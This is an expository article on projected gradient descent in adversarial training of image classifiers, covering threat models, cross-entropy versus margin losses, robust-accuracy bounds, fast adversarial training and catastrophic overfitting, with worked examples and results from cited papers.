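# Projected gradient descent in adversarial training, and which loss the attack should maximise

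## Adversarial examples, losses and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input changed, within an agreed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person could not see the change, but GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave the photograph a different label. Researchers can now produce such inputs easily, but in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) describe their mechanism as still poorly understood.

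Adversarial training has held up best as a defence. It updates the model's weights on perturbed examples made against the current model. Trainers usually make those examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input to increase a loss function and moves it back inside the perturbation limit. Researchers usually test the finished model with the same attack. They disagree about which loss PGD should maximise, and the disagreement is hard to follow without exact definitions of what an attacker may do and what counts as success.

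### The threat model and the budget

A threat model states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say every defence should be presented with one, because a claim of robustness that doesn't specify the attacker is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Here the attacker's goal is any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) rather than one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The attacker is usually assumed to have "white-box" access, meaning access to the model, its weights and the details of the defence. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out.

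The allowed changes are normally a matter of size. Write $x$ for the original image, as a list of pixel values, and $x'$ for the altered one. The most common rule caps the maximum norm of the difference:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon.$$

Each pixel value may change by at most ε, the perturbation budget, and all of them may change at once. The permitted images form a box around the original.

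Two settings recur throughout the literature. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Its standard budget is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to eight levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. (Some papers round this to 0.031.) MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and its standard budget is ε = 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, nearly ten times as large. The larger budget is reasonable because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, each pixel is close to a plain record of ink or no ink, and people can easily read such images under heavy distortion. The budget has to stay below 0.5, because at that size the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey and no classifier can do better than guess.

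Real attackers are not confined to the box and can, for example, rotate a picture or stick something on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede that such norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are well defined and because a model that fails inside the box will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Logits, errors and losses

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an input into $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and answers with the class whose logit is highest. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

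$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Let $y$ be the true class. The quantity that everyone ultimately cares about is the 0-1 error, which is 1 if the highest logit belongs to a class other than $y$ and 0 otherwise. Two smoother functions do most of the work in its place, and Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, give them side by side. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class:

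$$\mathrm{CE}(z,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

The margin loss, which many papers call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

$$\mathrm{M}(z,y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class is the true one. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy is −log 0.665, or 0.41. The margin loss is 1 − 2 = −1. The prediction is correct, so the 0-1 error is 0.

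The margin loss is positive when the model misclassifies an input and negative when it classifies it correctly. Cross-entropy does not always determine whether the prediction is correct. With three classes, a value below 0.69 means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is correct, while a value above 1.10 means that it has less than a third, so the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction may be right or wrong, depending on how the remaining probability is split between the other two classes.

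A gradient method can't maximise the 0-1 error directly because the error's gradient is zero wherever it exists. If the attacker nudges a pixel of the image above, the logits might go from (2, 1, 0) to (1.9, 1.1, 0), which is progress, but the error stays at 0 until the image crosses the decision boundary, and then jumps to 1. The attacker therefore maximises a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the error count, in the hope that the error will also increase.

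Training runs into the same obstacle, as the error count is just as flat when the weights vary. Using a surrogate loss is well justified there, because the surrogates used in training are upper bounds on the 0-1 error, as Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Lowering the surrogate therefore lowers an upper bound on the error. (For cross-entropy this holds if the logarithm is to base 2, because a wrong answer leaves the true class with at most half the probability, and the loss is then at least 1.) The attacker tries to raise the surrogate instead, and raising an upper bound need not raise the error. Much of the later argument over the attack's loss stems from this difference.

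### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Measuring it exactly would require knowing, for each input, whether the model misclassifies any point in the box. Checking every point is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and if each can take 17 levels (the original and eight on either side), the box contains up to 17^3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

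An attack therefore searches the box for a misclassified image. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that input, but an attack can also miss adversarial examples that exist, so the robust accuracy it measures is at or above the true value.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which established PGD-based adversarial training, shows how much the search affects measured robust accuracy. The same CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. Gowal and colleagues later used a variant of PGD to lower the robust accuracy of the group's released CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%.

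Combining attacks tightens the bound, provided that the combination works image by image. Suppose a test set has ten images, all classified correctly when left alone. Attack A fools the model on images 1, 2, 3 and 4, and attack B on images 3, 4 and 5. Separately they give robust accuracies of 60% and 70%. Yet five different images now have a known adversarial example, so the true figure cannot exceed 50%. In general, one takes the worst result for each image over all the attacks and only then averages over the images:

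$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \min_{a} c(a(x)),$$

where $a(x)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces from $x$, and $c$ is 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not. Adding an attack to the set can lower this number or leave it alone. It cannot raise it.

The gain from combining attacks depends on how differently they behave. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined a fixed set of four attacks in AutoAttack. On the CIFAR-10 model released by Mądry's group, robust accuracy was 44.28% under the best single attack and 44.04% under all four, a difference of 24 images in a test set of 10,000. On a model by Xiao and colleagues, the figures were 20.44% and 18.50%, a difference of 194 images. The combined figure is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022),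 in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program to assemble sets of attacks and tested them on 45 leading defences from a public leaderboard. The results improved on the best evaluation then known for 29 of the defences.

Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and this bound can come close to the upper bound found by attacks. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests, a proof guarantees robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and the attacks show that it is at most 93.96%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 digits undecided. Such cases are rare, because these proofs generally work only for networks designed with the proof in mind. Most defences therefore have only an upper bound, which may be high because the model is robust or because the attack is weak.

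### The fast gradient sign method and gradient masking

The forerunner of PGD searches the box in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear model, where a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \eta$ for a vector of weights $w$. If no entry may move by more than ε, the score rises most when every entry moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With $n$ entries and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of entries. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the 3,072 small moves add up to about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

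Their guess was that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the gradient of a loss $J$ standing in for the weights:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ denotes the model's own weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). On MNIST with ε = 0.25 it drove the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. Training the deeper kind of network on FGSM examples as well as clean ones cut the 89.4% to 17.9%.

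That last figure measures resistance to only one attack, which takes little compute, so it doesn't establish that the defence is successful. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples at large budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. FGSM uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole width of the box, while PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

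More steps do not help if the gradients are useless. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are misleading or vanish, so that gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. The three-class example shows how easily this can happen. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class, here (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 does not change which is highest, so the model gives the same answer to every image and is exactly as easy to fool. But in floating-point arithmetic the softmax of (2000, 1000, 0) is exactly (1, 0, 0), so the gradient is zero. PGD on cross-entropy therefore stays where it started, and the image is counted as robust. The margin loss would still give PGD a nonzero gradient to follow.

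Changing the loss is not always enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined an image classifier whose loss surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed. Switching off the model's built-in randomness smoothed the surface considerably but left a significant local minimum. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether an attack without gradients beats the attacks with them, which is a warning sign because gradient-based attacks have strictly more information. The model by Xiao and colleagues shows this sign. One gradient-based attack in AutoAttack did not fool it on a single image and the best of them left its accuracy at 32.34%, while a random search that used only the model's output scores reduced it to 20.44%.

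In the original formula for FGSM, $J$ is the cost used to train the network. This choice carried over to PGD, and most work still uses the same function, normally cross-entropy, as both the attack loss and the training loss. The attack is used both to test a model and to generate its training examples, so the choice of attack loss should be considered separately for each use. At test time the model is fixed and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the better loss is the one that finds more adversarial examples. During training the perturbed images affect the weights, and an attack that finds more errors at a given step does not necessarily produce a more robust model.

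## How PGD makes the adversarial examples in a training minibatch

A perturbation that fools a model may no longer fool it after the next weight update, so adversarial training has to make new adversarial examples all the way through. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as two nested optimisation problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

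Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled images, $\theta$ the weights, $\delta$ the perturbation and $L$ a loss, usually cross-entropy. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that lower the loss on those perturbed images. Both use the same $L$, so following the formula literally means using one function as both the attack loss and the training loss.

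The maximum is inside the average, so each image needs its own perturbation. Finding the best one exactly is NP-hard (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*), so in practice no one does this for large networks. PGD finds an approximate solution.

### One training step

A step starts with a minibatch, typically 128 images with their labels on CIFAR-10. For every image, the attack draws a random offset between −ε and ε for each pixel value and adds it, which gives a starting image $x^0$ somewhere in the box. It then applies the PGD update $K$ times:

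$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient has one entry for each pixel value, and the entry is positive where raising that value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α, the step size. The projection Π then replaces the result with the nearest permitted image. In the box this takes two clips. A value more than ε away from the original goes back to the limit, and a value outside the valid range of 0 to 1 goes back to 0 or 1. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, show that the two clips together are an exact projection onto the images that satisfy both limits. (PGD climbs the loss. The "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.)

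After $K$ steps the trainer freezes the perturbation. The weight update treats $\delta$ as a constant, computes the average loss on the perturbed batch and takes an ordinary gradient step to lower it, without differentiating through the attack. Mądry and colleagues justify this shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a result about the slope of a maximum, although neural networks do not meet its exact conditions. The whole loop is short:

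```
for each minibatch (x, y):
    delta = random values in [-eps, eps]
    delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x
    repeat K times:
        g     = gradient of L(theta, x + delta, y) in delta
        delta = clip(delta + alpha * sign(g), -eps, eps)
        delta = clip(x + delta, 0, 1) - x
    # delta is now a constant
    h     = gradient of the mean of L(theta, x + delta, y) in theta
    theta = theta - learning_rate * h
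```

The perturbed images then go to waste. The next minibatch faces slightly different weights and needs a new attack.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, both at 0.50, and a classifier with two classes gives the true class a lead of

$$m(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.1$$

over the other one. This lead is the true-class logit minus the wrong-class logit, so it is the margin loss with its sign reversed, and the model is right when it is positive. On the clean image it is 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.4. With two classes, cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, here 0.513.

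Let the budget be ε = 0.10, the step size 0.04 and the random start (+0.05, −0.02). The loss rises when the first pixel gets darker and the second gets lighter, so the sign of the gradient is (−1, +1) everywhere.

| | Offset | Image | Lead of the true class | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| Random start | (0.05, −0.02) | (0.55, 0.48) | 0.59 | 0.441 |
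| Step 1 | (0.01, 0.02) | (0.51, 0.52) | 0.39 | 0.517 |
| Step 2 | (−0.03, 0.06) | (0.47, 0.56) | 0.19 | 0.603 |
| Step 3 | (−0.07, 0.10) | (0.43, 0.60) | −0.01 | 0.698 |
| Step 4 | (−0.10, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.60) | −0.10 | 0.744 |

The random start happens to make the image easier to classify, and the first step only undoes that effect. The fourth step would take the offset to (−0.11, 0.14), which lies outside the budget, so the projection brings it back to the corner (−0.10, 0.10), where further steps would leave it.

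At the corner, the gradient of the loss is −0.525 times (0.40, 0.60) with respect to the weights (3, −2), and −0.525 with respect to the constant −0.1. The trainer then updates the weights and the constant with a learning rate of 0.1, which changes the lead to $3.021x_1 - 1.969x_2 - 0.048$. On the perturbed image, the lead rises from −0.10 to −0.02, so the model still narrowly misclassifies it.

Two features of this example do not carry over to real networks. First, the lead is linear in the pixels, so recomputing the gradient doesn't help, and a single FGSM step from the clean image would have reached the same corner. Second, there are only two classes, so cross-entropy falls whenever the lead rises. Cross-entropy and the margin loss therefore have gradients with the same signs and produce the same steps. With three or more classes, their gradients can point in different directions, so the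 choice of loss can change the attack.

### Why the step uses the sign of the gradient

PGD uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason FGSM does. The budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, so if the loss is linear, it rises most when every value moves as far as its cap allows in the direction of its gradient's sign. FGSM takes one such step across the whole budget, while PGD takes a series of smaller ones, each moving every pixel value by up to α from the current image.

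Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason for using the sign, which is that it makes the step size easier to choose. Raw gradients vary enormously in length. If the constant in the two-pixel classifier is changed from −0.1 to +9.5, the lead on the clean image becomes 10, and the model is so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy is about (−0.00014, 0.00009). Multiplied by 0.04, this gradient would move the first pixel by about five millionths per step, so the attack would need more than 10,000 steps to reach the edge of the budget, compared with three using the sign. Taking the sign doesn't help when the gradient rounds to exactly zero, as it does for the logits multiplied by 1,000.

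Tao and colleagues describe a drawback of the sign step. A sign step is a projected gradient step in which each pixel value has its own step size, inversely proportional to the size of its current gradient. Standard convergence proofs do not cover this rule, and it fails to converge on some simple convex problems. With a fixed α, for example, the attack can jump back and forth across a peak in the loss inside the box without ever settling on it.

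A Euclidean budget caps the overall length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$, and both halves of the update change. The pixels now share one allowance, so the best short move $d$ spends more of it where the gradient $g$ is larger:

$$d = \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The projection leaves $\delta$ alone if it is short enough and otherwise shrinks it to length ε without turning it:

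$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big).$$

Clipping to valid pixel values comes afterwards and can only shorten the perturbation further. In the two-pixel example, the Euclidean step points along (−0.83, 0.55) instead of (−1, +1). With ε = 0.10, the attacker can reduce the lead by at most 0.10 × √13, or 0.36. The lead is then still 0.04, so the prediction stays correct. The same ε was enough to change the prediction when it capped each pixel separately, because a corner of the box is 0.14 from the centre. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a corner is 55 times ε from the centre, so values of ε under the two norms are not comparable.

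### Number of steps, step size and random start

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 and a perturbation budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255.

The step size and number of steps determine how far the attack can move a pixel. Seven steps of 2 cover 14 levels, and the box is 16 levels wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge cannot reach the other. If the gradient keeps its sign, a pixel falls short of the best edge only when it starts within 2 levels of the wrong one, which happens one time in eight. On MNIST the 40 steps cover a distance of 0.4 and the box is 0.6 wide, so by the same reasoning a third of the pixels fall short (ignoring those that hit pure black or white first). A step size that is too large prevents the attack from examining the interior of the box. When α is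 at least 2ε, any step from anywhere in the box reaches or passes an edge, and the projection puts the image on a corner each time.

More steps bring the attack closer to the true maximum, up to a point. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on the same image, the loss rose similarly in each run and levelled off after a few steps. The number of steps also affects the trained model. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained one network with two steps and another with seven on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The seven-step network had higher robust accuracy against PGD-20 (22.8% versus 17.1%) but lower accuracy on clean images (59.9% versus 67.9%), and it took two and a half times as long to train.

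The random start avoids relying on the gradient at the clean image, which may be misleading, and it varies the attack from one epoch (a full pass through the training set) to the next. Shafahi and colleagues trace the idea of adding noise first to work on attacking models with masked gradients. An attacker testing a finished model often restarts PGD ten times or more and keeps the result that is worst for the model. Mądry and colleagues did not do this during training, because each image returns in every epoch and gets a new start then. Their experiments suggest that extra restarts would have added little anyway. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images from each dataset, the final losses for each image clustered closely, with no outliers.

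### What the attack costs

Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass from the loss to the pixels to compute the gradient. The weight update needs one more of each. PGD-K training therefore takes $K+1$ forward and backward passes per image, compared with one in ordinary training. That is eight for the CIFAR-10 settings above and 41 for MNIST. Ten restarts of a seven-step attack would take at least 71.

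Measured times agree fairly well with this count. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training of a large CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 training, almost seven times as long. Nearly all the extra time comes from the attack, so attempts to shorten training have reused its gradients to update the weights, cut the number of steps, or attacked fewer images.

### Reusing gradients: "free" adversarial training

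A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also give the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation. Ordinary PGD training uses only the pixel gradients during the attack and only the weight gradients during the update. The "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues uses both. After each pass, it takes one step on the weights to lower the loss and one step of size ε on the perturbation to raise it.

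One step per image would make a weak attack, so the trainer shows the network the same minibatch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total computation the same. The perturbation accumulates over these repeats. It also carries over to the next minibatch, where it is little more than an arbitrary starting point because it was computed for different images. Unlike in PGD, the weights also change between attack steps, so the network always trains on a perturbation computed with its previous weights.

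Despite these approximations, free training with $m = 8$ gave 46.8% robust accuracy against PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% for PGD-7 training. The $m = 8$ run took 785 minutes. With $m = 2$, robust accuracy was only 33.9%, so the repeats are necessary.

Much of the speed advantage depended on how the comparison was set up. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) modified each kind of training to use lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. They then measured how long a smaller CIFAR-10 network took to reach 45% robust accuracy on one graphics card.

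| Training | Passes per image | Seconds per epoch | Epochs needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| One-step | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |

An epoch of free training here counts every repeat, so 80 epochs cover the dataset ten times. The seconds per epoch follow the ratio 1:2:8 almost exactly. But PGD training needed so few epochs under the new schedule that free training no longer saved time. One-step training was almost three times as fast as either.

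### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

One-step training replaces PGD with FGSM, which Mądry and colleagues had found useless for training at large budgets. Wong and colleagues made it work by starting the step from a random point instead of the clean image. A CIFAR-10 model trained with steps of 8/255 from the clean image had a robust accuracy of 0.00% against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Random starts raised this to 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. PGD-7 training under the same conditions gave 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

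Wong and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Because these figures are exact, they rule out gradient masking in these networks, where a model seems robust only because its gradients are of little use to an attack.

The method is fragile, though. With a step of 16/255, which always ends on a corner of the box, robust accuracy was again 0.00%. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero while the model still withstands the one-step attack. In a CIFAR-10 run recorded by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23. Accuracy against FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so the model would have seemed greatly improved to someone who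 measured only that.

This happens because FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss. Its single step finds the worst corner of the box if the gradient is the same throughout the box. Training lowers the loss at the point where the step lands, and the network can achieve this without becoming robust, by bending its loss surface so that the gradient at the starting point leads to a harmless perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending as the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box, which is 1 if the loss is linear. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

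The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes training examples for which the one-step attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these examples appear as an early sign of the collapse, while the model still seems to be training normally.

In these runs, the attack and the training used the same loss function. This offered no protection, because the attack had stopped maximising that loss.

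Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it helps because the network trains on perturbations from all over the box instead of only the corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every ten-step PGD example to a corner before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the network did not need examples from the interior. They argue that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter on average, and that the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. The recommended settings produce perturbations about as long as those of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with that step and no randomness gave 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start, with training stopped before any collapse in both cases.

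*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another account, in which the random start helps the network recover after a collapse has begun. Its main experiment used FGSM training without a random start, but with a few batches of PGD whenever the collapse set in. The model relapsed several times but was robust at the end of training. The two accounts can both be true, since one concerns how a collapse begins and the other how it ends. The random start is only a partial remedy. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy at 10/255 was zero. At still larger budgets, free training and two-step PGD collapsed too.

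Later remedies adapt the attack's step size, start the attack from perturbations stored earlier in training, or add a penalty to the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, GradAlign, shrinks as the cosine similarity between the two gradients rises. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made one-step training about three times slower.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty of these methods with the same network, schedule and data. Some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs, are:

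| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the clean image | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| One step from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| One step with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| LIET (one step, removes label information) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

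The first row is not zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each model that did best against PGD on held-out images. When a run collapsed, that version came from before the collapse. Results with the random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, so much still depended on luck. The best fast methods come within about half a point of PGD and take less than half the time.

The PGD result in the last row uses weight averaging, which means testing a running average of the weights instead of their final values. Pan and Yao also used it for the fast methods. PGD training without it scored only 44.3%, so comparing the fast methods with that figure would make most of them look better than PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a similar result in a benchmark of this kind for another one-step method, which changes the norm used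 for the step. That method reached 49.6% with a noisy start and a consistency term added.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches to examine the collapse at a finer scale. Between consecutive saves, accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The running average of the weights kept its PGD-10 accuracy at 44–46% throughout. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed model, recomputing the one-step attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by about 70 to 77%. Because the loss changes so little along this line, gradient descent would barely push the weights back toward the average.

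Pan's remedy is to check accuracy against PGD-10 after each epoch and reset the weights to their running average if accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best. Combined with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images, this gave 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in about half the time of PGD training. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four did with it, but Pan calculates that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53% with the reset. The reset does not rescue plain FGSM training, where the running average deteriorates along with the weights.

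The check has to use a strong enough attack. During the collapse, accuracy against a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so anyone relying on that accuracy would have missed the failure.

### Attacking only selected examples

Another way to save time is to keep the full attack but run it on fewer images. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of each minibatch with PGD-10. Their more successful selection rule favours images near the decision boundary. It weights each image by the reciprocal of the absolute difference between the true-class logit and the highest wrong-class logit, then draws the quarter at random using these weights. For the first two epochs, when the logits are not yet informative, all images have equal weight. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked quarter plus a multiple of the cross-entropy on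 the whole clean batch. A second rule favours images whose gradients with respect to the model's parameters point in the same direction as the batch's average gradient.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-40) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on every image | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| PGD on a quarter, near the boundary | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| PGD on a quarter, by gradient direction | 73.5% | 32.2% |
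| PGD on a quarter, chosen at random | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| No attack | 89.3% | 11.6% |

On MNIST the boundary rule again matched the full attack, with 91.3% against 91.1%, and random choice was about two points behind. The boundary rule's ten-point lead over random choice on CIFAR-10 suggests that it matters which images the attack works on.

The claim that selection equals full PGD training is harder to accept. The full-PGD figure of 38.0% is low, given that Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 training reached 50.5% on a similar network under a stronger attack (50 steps, ten restarts). The last row is also odd. It gives an ordinary CIFAR-10 model 11.6% robust accuracy, but such a model should have almost none at this budget, and the one Shafahi and colleagues tested had 0.00% against only 20 steps. The attack therefore probably misses adversarial examples on the other models too. Ye and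 colleagues name AutoAttack among their tests but give no results for it, and they report a single figure per method, with no measure of variation between runs.

The method also saves less time than expected. Ten attack steps on a quarter of the images, plus the passes for the training loss, come to about 3.75 passes per image instead of 11, so training should take roughly a third of the time. On CIFAR-10 it took 198.5 minutes instead of 255.6, a 22% reduction that the paper describes as "nearly a 2×" saving. The best one-step methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark save more than half the training time, and results against AutoAttack support them.

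## The view that the attack should maximise the training loss

On one view, practice should follow the formula for adversarial training literally, so PGD should maximise the same function that the weight updates minimise, both when it makes training examples and when it tests the finished model. Mądry and colleagues define the problem this way, and their paper contains most of the best arguments for this view.

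### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, the trainer wants to lower the worst-case loss

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A change in the weights affects this number in two ways. It changes the loss at each perturbed image, and it may also change which perturbation is the worst. The training loop ignores the second effect, because it freezes the perturbation before updating the weights. Danskin's theorem, which dates from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is exactly right.

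The theorem requires $S$ to be compact, which the box is. It also requires the loss to be differentiable in the weights for every allowed perturbation, with a gradient that varies continuously in the weights and the perturbation together. Then $\phi$ has a slope in every direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains the perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ is differentiable and its gradient is simply $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$. A small enough step against a nonzero gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

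The two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows the theorem at work. Write the lead of the true class as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Within a budget of 0.10 the attacker can reduce it by at most $0.1(|w_1|+|w_2|)$, so the worst-case lead for the image (0.50, 0.50) is

$$0.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 + b - 0.1\big(|w_1|+|w_2|\big).$$

Since $w_1$ is positive and $w_2$ is negative, the derivatives with respect to the two weights are 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40 and 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.60. These are the pixel values at the corner where PGD ended. The weight update in that example used the same values, so holding the perturbation fixed gave the exact gradient of the worst case.

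The theorem applies to a maximiser of $L$. If PGD climbs some other function, its endpoint need not maximise $L$, and a training step that uses the gradient of $L$ there can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose the attacker has only two options, A and B, and the model has a single weight θ, currently 0. The loss is 1 + θ under A and 0.9 − θ under B, so A is the worst case. An attack that maximises a different function might pick B. The trainer would then raise θ, say to 0.05, which lowers the loss under B to 0.85 but raises the worst-case loss to 1.05.

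This is the main theoretical reason to use the same loss for the attack and the model during training. The argument requires only that the two losses peak at the same perturbation, so the attack could equally well maximise any increasing function of $L$, which has the same maximisers as $L$.

### Where the theorem does not apply

Mądry and colleagues concede that two of the theorem's assumptions fail for neural networks. Most networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. PGD also finds only approximate maximisers.

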